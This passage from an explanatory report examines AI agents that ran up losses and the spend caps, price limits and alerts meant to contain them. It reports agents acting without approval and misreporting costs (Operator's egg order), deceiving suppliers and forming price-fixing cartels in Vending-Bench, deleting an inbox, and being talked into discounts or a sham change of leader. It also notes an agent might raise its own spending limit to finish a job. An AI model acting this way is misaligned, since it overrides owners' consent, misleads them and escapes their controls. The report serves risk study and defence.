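| Missing approval | the agent buys without asking first | Meta reportedly switching on its promotions tool without asking |
| Endless retries | the agent repeats a step that can't succeed | two booksellers' programs reacting to each other |
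| Misread scope | the agent takes on more than the owner meant | Meta's tool advertising a gift code as 100% off |

### Discounts on request

In the spring of 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic set up the experiment, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs for help with restocking. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius this.

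The customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. They persuaded it to issue many discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. The cubes started as one employee's joke and became popular. The agent quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a large batch and selling it for less than it had paid.

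The agent was offering Anthropic employees 25% off when one employee pointed out that Anthropic staff made up 99% of its customers. The discount loses money on anything marked up by less than a third. A drink that costs $2.00 and normally sells for $2.50 brings in only $1.88 at 25% off. The agent agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

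Some of the agent's mistakes had nothing to do with bargaining. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. That would explain the discounts but not the Irn-Bru, since ordering it would have pleased the customer and made $85.

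Unlike the buyers of the 1p goods in 2014, who took advantage of a fault they hadn't caused, Anthropic's staff brought about the low prices themselves by asking for them. Ordinary customers would probably haggle less than people who test AI for a living, so this may happen less often in a public shop than it did in the office one. But a public shop has many more customers, and if one of them gets a free item by sending a particular message, that message can spread as quickly as news of a pricing error.

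### What the second phase fixed

Anthropic changed many things at once for the second phase. *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), a system for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory list that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. The agent could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

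Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a new instruction that required the agent to check cost and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The agent's prices went up and its promised deliveries got slower, but both became realistic. The check serves the same purpose as a repricer's price floor, except that a repricer's owner enters the floor for each item, while the agent has to find out the cost of something the shop has never sold.

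A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, banned prices that left a margin below 50%, and required its approval for all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the chief executive also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On a $20 item, a 25% discount gives up $5 and a full refund gives up $20, so one extra refund cancels out the saving from four avoided discounts.

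Seymour Cash, the AI agent acting as the shop's chief executive, turned down more than a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of it. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as the shop's other agent, and Anthropic found that the two shared many blind spots. A repricer has the same weakness if it checks a price several times against the same wrong shipping charge.

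The improvement is real, but its causes are hard to separate because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed. Anthropic also says its staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

Some had moved on to more inventive requests. An engineer proposed a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price turned out higher. The shop's loss would have been

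400 × (January price − $0.65)

or $60 at 80 cents a pound and $400 at $1.65, with no upper limit. Another employee then mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts, and the agent cancelled the plan. A limit on purchases wouldn't have caught this promise, because no money would have left the shop until January.

In another exchange, the first agent tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a separate episode, a man named Mihir suggested the name "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for it. The agent then announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and Anthropic's researchers had to take back control. Neither episode cost much, but someone who can persuade an agent that a different person is in charge may not need to haggle over prices.

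Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who had no reason to protect it. According to a summary of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent received $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. Many of the problems that the office trial had seemed to fix quickly returned with the new customers.

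### A simulated year

Because an office shop is slow to run and impossible to repeat exactly, Andon Labs also tests models in simulations called Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI, an agent in the second version runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It handles stock, prices and daily fees, and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

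Each run starts with $500. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. In a contest reported in July 2026, three models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The contest isn't directly comparable with the solo runs because rivals take customers and can also agree to raise prices.

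Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the solo test. Opus 4.6 made about 13% of that. The estimate isn't based on an actual shopkeeper's result, and a real shopkeeper might do much worse, but the models could clearly have earned much more.

The averages are a poor guide to the risk of disaster. An average of $8,000 could come from five runs with similar results, or from four at $10,000 and one bankruptcy. The worst of the five runs matters more than the average to an owner deciding whether to give an agent real money.

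Claude Opus 4.8 did worse at business than the earlier Opus 4.7, partly because it was weak at resisting hostile agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it otherwise behaved better than its predecessors. It joined fewer price cartels, and Andon Labs found none of the deceptive conduct it had seen in earlier models.

That improvement didn't last. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In one run, it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

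In the contest between the three models, each was paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. GPT-5.6 Sol, made by OpenAI, proposed by email that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch). If customers bought 30 bottles a day from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices were equal, each machine would have made a profit of $6.50 a day under the agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol would have made $19.20 a day by undercutting the others.

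A repricer would also have undercut its competitors by a penny, but it wouldn't first have asked them to hold their prices. The high prices discussed earlier arose without any agreement, which makes them hard to challenge in court. An agent that negotiates by email creates the agreement and written evidence of it. Whether this counts as a runaway incident depends on what the owner intended. A law-abiding owner who asked only for profit didn't intend a cartel. But an alarm that detects losses wouldn't catch it, because the cartel makes money.

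Another weakness of simulations is that a model may recognise one and behave differently. Andon Labs also runs real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with agents making all the business decisions, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It later put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 there before GPT replaced it. That figure is hard to judge without the café's accounts, since new cafés with human managers often lose money too.

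AI agents have improved most clearly at accounting for costs. Newer models usually set prices that cover the purchase price when they are given it and told to check it. They have improved much less at resisting people who try to cheat them. Dishonesty towards suppliers and competitors rises and falls from one model to the next, so an owner can't assume that an upgrade will reduce it.

### Eggs without permission

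OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent, spent a user's money without being asked to. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could compare prices, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, another delivery service. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase, he wrote in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted.

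The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees, plus a tip, added $18.24, for a total of $31.43, the sum recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees. If Fowler had set a $25 limit and the program had checked it against Operator's figure, the order would have gone through. A cost cap that relies on double-counted sales fails in the same way.

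According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Futurism, Operator was supposed to get the user's approval before placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake. The company was investigating why the agent sometimes failed to ask, and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. Fowler's permission to add eggs to a basket may have been ambiguous, although he gave it for a different shop and only to check a price.

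According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, ChatGPT's agent mode asks for permission before making a purchase and refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. OpenAI acknowledges that risks remain.

An agent can lose an instruction to ask before acting. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to confirm with her before acting on her email. It began deleting her inbox, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, Yue explained that the agent had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and a program that shortens a long record to fit may drop the sentence that required approval. No money was involved, but an agent told to confirm every purchase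 could lose that instruction in the same way.

Operator had the card and only an instruction not to use it, whereas Anthropic gave Project Vend's shop agent no means of paying a supplier, even in the second phase. A person had to make every purchase, so the agent couldn't spend the money even if it forgot the rule about purchases or a customer talked it out of following it.

The older complaint about Meta's promotions tool also concerned approval, but in that case Meta had changed a setting that advertisers could find and switch off. Fowler had no such setting to check, and Operator might have responded to the same request by asking for approval on one day and buying without it on another.

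### 15,000 calls in an hour

The largest of these bills came from an agent that a financial services company used to resolve discrepancies in the accounts. It encountered a corrupted blank value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and in less than an hour it made over 15,000 calls to paid services, which cost about $50,000.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers the report. Nobody has named the company, so outsiders can't check the figures or learn how the loop ended. Mandiant's account is better evidence than an anonymous post because Mandiant works with companies on incidents like this one, but it also sells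 protection against them.

The figures imply at least 250 calls a minute at an average of about $3.33 each. In the Meta failure of April 2023, the advertiser with the $50,000 daily budget lost roughly $10,000 an hour. The accounting agent spent money at least five times as fast.

Retrying makes sense when a fault is temporary. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. A busy server that answers half the time takes two attempts on average, and a program that gives up after five will succeed 97% of the time. But if the data are corrupt and the tool can't handle them, p is zero and every attempt will fail. An agent can't always tell which kind of fault it has hit, because it gets only an error message in both cases.

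Each retry can also cost more than the one before. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and many agents send the whole record with every call. Suppose the first attempt costs one cent and each failure adds enough text to raise the cost of the next attempt by one cent. A hundred attempts then cost $50.50, instead of $1 if each had cost the same as the first. The cost per attempt stops growing only when the record reaches the most text the model can accept, or when the program shortens it.

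The booksellers' programs were also stuck in a loop, but theirs cost almost nothing. The price of the fly book could reach $23.7 million without harming anyone, because nobody would pay it. An agent stuck in a loop of calls to a paid service is charged for every call, so it loses money from the first minute.

Owners may learn of such a bill late. On Amazon's cloud service, the activity log records an agent's action within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). The accounting agent ran up its whole bill in less than an hour, so an alert based on billing data with a similar delay would have arrived long after the money was spent. An alert based on the number of calls could have caught the problem five minutes after the start, when the bill was around $4,200.

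The agent had permission to change the company's billing databases directly, and its loop disrupted live transactions. The $50,000 computing bill doesn't include the cost of that disruption. If the agent had only been able to propose corrections, the loop would have run up the same bill without changing the company's records.

### Jobs that grew

On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Its owner wanted it to connect to the network and index it, and had given it access to Amazon's cloud service. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the agent rented servers for a scan and had run up a bill of $6,531.30 by the time its owner shut it down after 24 hours.

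Indexing a hobby network can be a small job if the agent starts from the network's existing public records, as one member suggested in the group's chat. Lan Tian's account includes a calculation for scanning fd00::/8, a block of 2¹²⁰ addresses set aside for private networks. At a billion addresses a second, a full scan would take more than 40 billion billion years. The owner's request included no budget that would have ruled out the expensive approach of scanning every address.

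Lan Tian says members of the network deliberately tried to mislead the agent and waste its paid data traffic. Their efforts added to the bill, although it's unclear how much. The evidence is limited because Lan Tian wasn't the person who paid, and at least one member of the chat suspected at first that the agent was a scam.

Meta's promotions tool had few possible actions, so a cap on the size of discounts would have been enough. The DN42 agent could choose how many servers to rent and what to scan, so its owner would have needed to foresee each choice or limit its total spending.

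A job can also grow gradually as the user approves each step the agent suggests. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, was writing code with Claude from his phone over dinner when he noticed that his weekend's work had cost $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Jenkins blamed part of the waste on the agent's mistakes and part on approving one suggestion after another until he ended up with something he didn't want. Many of his staff had spending limits, but he had none.

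A prepaid balance normally puts a hard limit on spending, because the agent has to stop when the money runs out. Jenkins had set his to refill with $1,000 from his card whenever it was empty, which removed the limit. He then had to notice the series of $1,000 charges himself.

Lichtenberg also cites reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff uncapped access. These sums are far larger, but most of the spending probably came from thousands of employees using the tools as their employers invited them to, which makes these cases of poor budgeting rather than runaway incidents in the sense used here.

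| Case | Amount | Duration | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs | $31.43 | one order | – |
| Jenkins's wallet | $1,000 | a weekend | about $21 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531.30 | about 24 hours | about $270 |
| Accounting agent | about $50,000 | under an hour | over $50,000 |
| One Meta advertiser, April 2023 | $60,000 | about six hours | about $10,000 |

The big bills run up by agents so far have been for computing, while losses from buying and selling goods have mostly been small. This may partly be because companies have given agents the most freedom with computing. But shopping is also slower, since an agent has to find a product, fill a basket and get through a checkout, and a shop can often cancel an order before it ships. A computing supplier delivers as soon as the order is placed and can't take the computing back. "There's no refund button," Jenkins said of Claude. Sellers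 who used Amazon's warehouses in 2014 had a similar problem, because they couldn't recall parcels that had already shipped.

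## Spend caps and price limits

A supplier can't take back computing that an agent has used, so a limit has to take effect before the money is spent. The simplest limits are on amounts. Price floors and ceilings limit prices, and spend caps limit total spending in a period. A hard cap stops spending when it is reached, while a soft cap only warns the owner or lets spending continue. Many caps are softer than they sound, including the daily budget in advertising.

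### What a daily budget allows

On the large advertising platforms, a daily budget is an average. Google can charge most campaigns up to twice the average daily budget in a day and up to 30.4 times that budget in a month, because an average month has 30.4 days, according to Google's *About spending limits*. Google set the daily limit at twice the budget in October 2017, according to Optmyzr's *AdWords can now spend twice your daily budget*.

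In 2023, Meta could spend up to 25% over an advertiser's daily budget. A newer notice to advertisers, which appears in Jon Loomer Digital's *Increased Budget Flexibility*, raises that to 75%, with a weekly limit of seven times the daily budget. Meta's documentation gives both figures. *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, updated in October 2025, gives 75%, but *Budgets*, updated a month later, still gives 25%.

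Since May 2023, Amazon has let campaigns spend up to double the daily budget by using money left over from earlier days, according to its *New sponsored ads daily budgeting policy and options* (2023). The advertiser can reduce the allowance to 25%. Seller_suWg5s9gNkZaN, whose campaigns had spent double for two days, complained that it could not be set to zero. OpenAI, which sells advertising in ChatGPT, also lets campaigns spend up to double the daily budget in a day, and up to seven times the daily budget between Sunday and Saturday, according to its *Daily budgets*.

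For a daily budget of $100, the limits are:

| Platform | Most in one day | Most over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $200 | $3,040 a month |
| Meta | $175 | $700 a week |
| Amazon | $200 | $3,100 in a 31-day month |
| ChatGPT | $200 | $700 a week |

If a Google campaign with this budget breaks on the first of the month and buys worthless clicks as fast as the rules allow, it wastes $200 a day until it reaches $3,040 on the sixteenth day, when Google stops it. The limit resets on the first of the next month, according to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*, so the campaign starts wasting money again if nobody has fixed it. If the fault instead began in the middle of a month and the campaign had spent nothing until then, it could waste $3,040 in the second half of that month and another $3,040 in the first half of the next, or $6,080 in about 30 days.

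Google sets no daily limit for campaigns that pay per conversion, so a campaign with a $100 daily budget could spend its whole monthly limit of $3,040 in one day. Google also aims to spend the full monthly amount when an advertiser schedules ads only at weekends, so eight days of ads on the same budget could cost $1,600 instead of $800.

Meta's allowances can also combine. If an advertiser lets groups of ads share up to 20% of their budgets, a group with a $10 budget can spend ($10 + $2) × 1.75 = $21 in a day. For the advertiser with the $50,000 daily budget in April 2023, the increase in the daily allowance from 25% to 75% would have raised Meta's maximum daily charge from $62,500 to $87,500.

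Lowering the budget may not help once a campaign has gone wrong. OpenAI bases each day's limit on the highest budget active that day. An advertiser who cuts a $100 budget to $25 at noon can still pay $200 that day, so pausing the campaign is safer.

Google does not charge advertisers for clicks that exceed a campaign's limit. If a campaign with a $20 daily limit receives $23 worth of clicks, Google charges $20 and covers the other $3. An Amazon employee made a similar promise about the monthly limit in *Overall daily budget increase after add buget cap*, a discussion started by Seller_7BK18nBuaqhtX, but another seller doubted that Amazon ever adjusts the invoices.

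### Many small budgets

Most of these limits apply to a single campaign. A shop with 40 Google campaigns at $25 a day each has approved average spending of $1,000 a day and up to $2,000 on a single day. Software that can create campaigns can raise the total without exceeding any individual limit.

A limit on the whole account solves this if it covers everything. According to Jon Loomer Digital, Meta offers a lifetime limit for an account and a limit for each campaign that stops all its ads. Amazon's *How to plan and set up your advertising budget for Sponsored Products* explains that advertisers can group campaigns into a portfolio and stop them all at a shared limit. Amazon also has an account-level cap on the average daily budget for Sponsored Products, its standard search ads. Someone replying to Seller_7BK18nBuaqhtX warned that Sponsored Display, another kind of Amazon ad, has its own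 budgets outside the cap.

A prepaid balance also limits total spending, unless it refills automatically, as Jenkins's did. New paying customers of Google's Gemini API, which lets other programs use Google's models, start by prepaying at least $10.

### Why spending passes the cap

A program can spend money faster than the billing system can count it. The amount spent beyond the cap is roughly

overshoot = spending rate × reporting delay

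The forum post *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* describes a company that had an €80 budget alert on its Google account. Automated traffic unrelated to its users ran up more than €54,000 in Gemini charges. At the average rate of about €4,150 an hour, spending would have passed €80 in just over a minute. The alert arrived a few hours late, and charges had reached about €28,000 by the time the company reacted. The final bill was almost twice that because some charges had not yet been processed.

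This traffic was probably fraud by outsiders rather than a runaway incident, but the billing data would be just as delayed for a faulty agent. A hard cap of €80 with a ten-minute delay would have limited the bill to about €770, nearly ten times the cap but less than 2% of what the company was charged.

Cloud providers' budget tools have often only sent warnings, based on delayed data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. AWS tells customers that they may pass a budget threshold before they receive a notice. A customer can set the tool to block new resources automatically, but the block relies on the same delayed data, and servers already running can continue to cost money.

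Two cases from the last section show how much the delay matters. The table also includes a case in which someone used a stolen Gemini key to spend $82,314 in 48 hours on an account that usually cost $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*.

| Case | Spending per hour | Overshoot after 10 minutes | Overshoot after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | $270 | $45 | $3,240 |
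| Stolen Gemini key | $1,715 | $286 | $20,580 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $8,333 | $600,000 |

The last figure is hypothetical, since the accounting agent ran for less than an hour.

Faster reporting can cost more. Snowflake, which runs databases for other companies, lets customers update their budgets every hour but charges for the extra computing, according to its *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025).

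### Hard stops at cloud providers in 2026

Google introduced monthly dollar limits for Gemini API projects on March 16, 2026. According to Stephen and Babar (2026) in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, a limit takes about ten minutes to take effect once it is reached, and customers are responsible for anything they spend in that time. In advertising, by contrast, Google covers the overshoot.

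A broader version for Google Cloud followed in July as a preview. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises that caps on AI services take effect within minutes, partly because Google uses estimated costs instead of waiting for the final ones. The estimates ignore discounts, so a customer who pays 20% below list price would reach a $1,000 cap after spending $800.

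Google made spend caps for Google Cloud generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). They cover only four services, and each cap applies to one service in one project, as Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains. A company with 30 projects that use all four services would need 120 caps. At $500 each, they would allow $60,000 of spending a month. After a cap is reached, requests already under way still finish, and charges for storage and other lasting resources continue.

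AWS announced its own spend limits on September 16, 2026, and has released them to a limited number of customers. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the customer's resources and promises that the bill won't exceed the chosen amount. It can also block new resources as spending approaches the limit, which leaves room for late charges. Google instead advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. That works when overspending builds slowly, but in the €54,000 case the cap would have had to be almost €700 lower, which is impossible with a budget of €80.

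AWS won't accept a limit below its own estimate of the month's likely spending, and it raises the minimum if the previous month was expensive. A customer who has just had a costly accident may therefore be unable to set a low limit when one seems most necessary.

The providers also differ in what happens after a stop:

| Limit | What it stops | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spend cap | new use of one service in one project | automatically on the first of the month, or when someone lifts the cap |
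| AWS spend limit | the project | after that month, or when the owner raises the limit |
| Vercel spend management | web projects | when someone restarts each project |

Vercel, which hosts websites, now pauses projects by default when spending reaches the set amount, according to its *Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default*. Vercel's *Spend Management* explains that projects stay paused even if the customer raises the amount. In Google's July preview, the block also remained until somebody lifted it. Google has since added an automatic reset, so a faulty program can spend the full amount again each month. Lifting a Google cap early is also risky because the cap won't trigger again that month unless the customer increases the amount.

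### Choosing the number

A cap many times normal spending does little to limit a failure, while a tight one cuts off profitable sales. Let m be the profit from an extra dollar of advertising, after paying for the advertisement. Raising the daily cap by a dollar earns m on every day when the shop could profitably use the money, and loses a dollar on every day when a runaway program reaches the cap. The higher cap is worthwhile only if

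m × good days > runaway days

Suppose a shop normally spends $100 a day on advertising and makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar it spends. On ten busy days a year, it could profitably spend $300. A cap of $150 costs it $75 on each of those days, or $750 a year. Raising the cap to $300 recovers the $750 but adds $150 to the loss from each runaway day, so the higher cap makes the shop more money if there are fewer than five runaway days a year.

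The shop might also consider a $2,000 cap in case a celebrity mentions its product. That cap would earn at most $850 more than the $300 cap on the day of the mention, and would add $1,700 to the loss on a runaway day. The higher cap makes sense only if such mentions are more than twice as common as runaway failures. Few shops have seen enough of either to estimate how often they happen, but most could keep the lower cap and raise it by hand when a celebrity mentions them.

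The owner can schedule the increase for predictable busy days and keep the cap low for the rest of the year. Amazon's *Budgets* describes rules that can, for example, double a budget on Black Friday. Meta lets advertisers schedule increases to as much as eight times the daily budget.

Amazon also has rules that raise a budget when a campaign performs well, and these are more dangerous. In one of Amazon's examples, the budget rises by 20% when sales reach five times the advertising cost. If a tracking fault counts every sale twice, this rule will raise the budget of a campaign whose sales are only two and a half times its advertising cost.

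Google's account limits have a similar weakness. Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, had a budget alert at A$10 when an attacker began using his Gemini access overnight. His account also had a $2,000 limit, but Google automatically moved it to a higher tier once spending passed $1,000. The new limit was at least ten times higher, and the bill reached A$25,672.86, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. Google apparently waived the charge. Automatic increases are convenient for a growing business, but they can also raise the limit for a runaway program, because its spending looks much like growth until somebody checks what the program is doing.

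Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that providers should set hard caps by default and let customers remove them by ticking a clearly worded box. He expects most businesses to prefer error messages to a surprise $10,000 bill. He is probably right about hobby projects and new agents, but an established shop can lose more from an outage than from a bill. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges via Firebase API key*, a customer complains that a burst of about CA$2,918 in disputed charges triggered a monthly cap, which also cut off legitimate users.

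A cap can also stop a service by mistake. In August 2026, Google cut off a customer who had used ¥9,089 of a ¥20,000 limit, and the service was still unavailable 15 hours later, according to *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026). Giving each job its own cap reduces this risk, because an experiment that overspends can't shut down the checkout. But it brings back the problem of many small budgets, so the owner also needs a limit on the total.

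### Price floors and ceilings

A marketplace can check each price before displaying it, so a price limit need not have any overshoot. But a price floor limits only the loss on each item:

loss = (cost − floor) × items sold

If a product costs a seller £60 and the seller sets a price floor of £50, perhaps to allow for clearance sales, the seller can lose £10 on each sale, or £10,000 on a stock of 1,000. To limit the total loss, the seller has to raise the floor to £60 or offer fewer items at a time.

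Amazon lets sellers set a minimum and maximum price on the marketplace, separately from any limits in their repricer. Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C listed a £599 product at £10 to look at the fees, and a reply said that a listing becomes inactive if its price falls below the minimum. A £500 minimum would have taken the product off sale before anyone could buy it. The seller could still have lowered the minimum first, but few people would do that just to see a fee.

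Amazon also looks for suspected price errors and can remove a listing even if the seller hasn't set a limit. Another seller in the same discussion said that Amazon normally removes a listing immediately after an absurd price change, and was puzzled that it hadn't done so for the £10 price. The same seller objected to the removals, saying that Amazon shouldn't dictate a price range. Forum posts can't show how often Amazon removes correctly priced goods or misses real errors, but any automatic check will do some of both. A rule that blocks price cuts of more than half would have caught the £10 price, but it would also block a clearance sale at 60% off and miss the false £4.49 shipping charge on a £50 item.

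The seller's own floor can be more precise, because the seller knows what the goods cost. If the £50 item costs £47 including fees, a £47 floor blocks the drop to £45.51. But thousands of floors are hard to keep up to date, and one seller who replied to Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S about the shipping fault had more than 3,000 products to price. A floor set as a percentage of the current price needs less work but can drift downwards. If a program may cut the price by up to 20% each time, ten cuts can take a £50 item to £5.37. To prevent this, the percentage has to be based on a fixed price or on the cost.

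A ceiling involves the same trade-off. A £60 ceiling on that item blocks an absurd price but forces the seller to sell at a loss if the cost rises to £62.

### Where to enforce the limit

A limit built into a pricing or advertising program can fail when the program does. This happened to the price floor in RepricerExpress and apparently to Meta's cost caps in April 2023. Meta's daily budgets, which count money spent instead of predicted sales, worked better. A useful limit therefore needs code separate from the program it limits and, where possible, different data.

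The program must also be unable to change the limit. Some sellers set their Amazon advertising budgets through BQool. An active Amazon budget rule can override those budgets even when the seller has disabled BQool's budget manager, so the seller may not know which program set the current budget. Google Cloud requires a specific permission to set or lift a spend cap, and an owner can withhold it from an agent. AWS lets the project owner raise a limit at any time, so an agent with the owner's full permissions could raise its own. It could do this without bad intent, because an agent told to finish a job may treat a paused service as an error to fix.

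Even a spending limit at the bank, far from the program, can fail, as Davies's case shows. His card had run out of funds after about A$10,000 of charges, but another A$15,000 came through while he was talking to Google's support staff. Google bills for computing after the customer has used it, so the customer still owes the money if the card is declined.

A limit works best outside the program that spends the money or sets the prices, with whoever can refuse the next order before it is delivered. Marketplaces can enforce limits on prices, advertising platforms on advertisements, and cloud providers on computing. A bank can also enforce a limit when the supplier takes payment before delivery.

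Advertisers on Meta have less choice, because Meta runs the bidding software, counts the spending and enforces the budget. They can't move the limit outside Meta, but they can set daily budgets low enough that they could afford to lose 1.75 times the combined total of all their campaigns in one day.

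## Rate limits, anomaly alerts and automatic stops

A daily budget limits how much an advertiser can lose in a day but not how quickly. Search Engine Land reported that during Meta's April 2023 failure, one online shop lost its whole $13,000 budget in three hours and got nothing for it. A rate limit slows such a loss by restricting how many actions a program can take, how much it can spend, or how much it can change a price in a given time.

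### Limits on speed

A daily budget of $13,000 averages about $542 an hour. If separate software had capped the shop's spending at twice that rate, $1,083 an hour, the same three hours would have cost $3,250 and the budget would have lasted twelve hours. Under that cap, if the fault had begun at 2 a.m. and the owner had paused the campaign at 9 a.m., the shop would have lost about $7,600. If the software had switched the campaign off when it reached the first hour's limit and kept it off, the shop would have lost $1,083.

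The difference is larger in a failure that lasts for days. *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) describes four AI agents that got stuck in a loop in November 2025 and kept paying for calls to language models. The team had logs and monitoring but no hard limit. The account is second-hand, so the figures are uncertain, but they imply that the agents spent an average of $178 an hour. A limit of $50 an hour would have cut the bill to $13,200 if the agents had resumed spending every hour, and to $50 if they had stayed off after first reaching the limit.

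A limit of $200 an hour might have made no difference, because the loop spent money more slowly than that. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour would have reached the same limit in about 15 seconds. Hourly limits therefore work well against sudden failures, but slow failures need a daily or per-job cap. The opposite gap, a long-term limit with no shorter one, is also common. BestHub's *Burned $1400 in an Hour* reports that a user of the coding tool Cursor lost $1,400 to a loop because the tool had a monthly limit but no daily or per-task limit.

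Owners can also limit the number of calls, which a program can count immediately, but calls vary in price. AI Productivity describes an agent loop that cost $6,000 overnight and estimates that a cap of ten rounds would have kept the bill under $1,500, which is still up to $150 a round. A limit on calls to a language model also does not cover what the agent buys with its tools. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that such a limit would not have covered the bill for the DN42 scan, which came from Amazon's cloud service.

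A rate limit on prices restricts how much a price can change in a given period. If sellers could have blocked any fall of more than 20% in an hour, a £20 item would have cost at least £16 during the hour when RepricerExpress was sending prices of 1p. A slow spiral can still reach an extreme price under this kind of limit. With a maximum rise of 10% a day, the fly book would still have climbed from $134.97 to about $17,400 in 51 days, so the seller would also have needed a price ceiling.

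### Baseline, threshold and action

An anomaly trigger compares a system's behaviour with what is normal for it. It needs a baseline, a threshold for deviation from that baseline, and an action to take when the system passes the threshold.

The clothes seller who lost $12,500 in April 2023 rarely spent $1,000 on any day, according to AdExchanger. She could have set a threshold of $1,000 a day, ten times her usual Sunday spending of about $100. If her account spent the money evenly over six hours, it would have passed that threshold after about half an hour. An automatic pause at that point would have saved her $11,500. An email alert would have saved as much only if she had been awake that night to read it.

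A lower threshold catches failures sooner but also produces more false alarms, which add up quickly across a large business. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 campaigns every hour, and each check of a healthy campaign has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm:

10,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 240 false alarms a day

If one campaign a day fails and the check catches it, only one of that day's 241 alarms is real. At five minutes each, the 240 false alarms take 20 hours of staff time. A shop with 40 campaigns has about one false alarm a day, which is tolerable.

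The agency could reduce false alarms by requiring two abnormal checks in a row. If false alarms were independent of each other, they would fall to about one every four days, but the reduction is usually smaller because whatever makes a campaign unusually busy at 10 a.m. is often still happening at 11. The second check also delays every real alarm by an hour, and an hour of the accounting agent's loop cost about $50,000.

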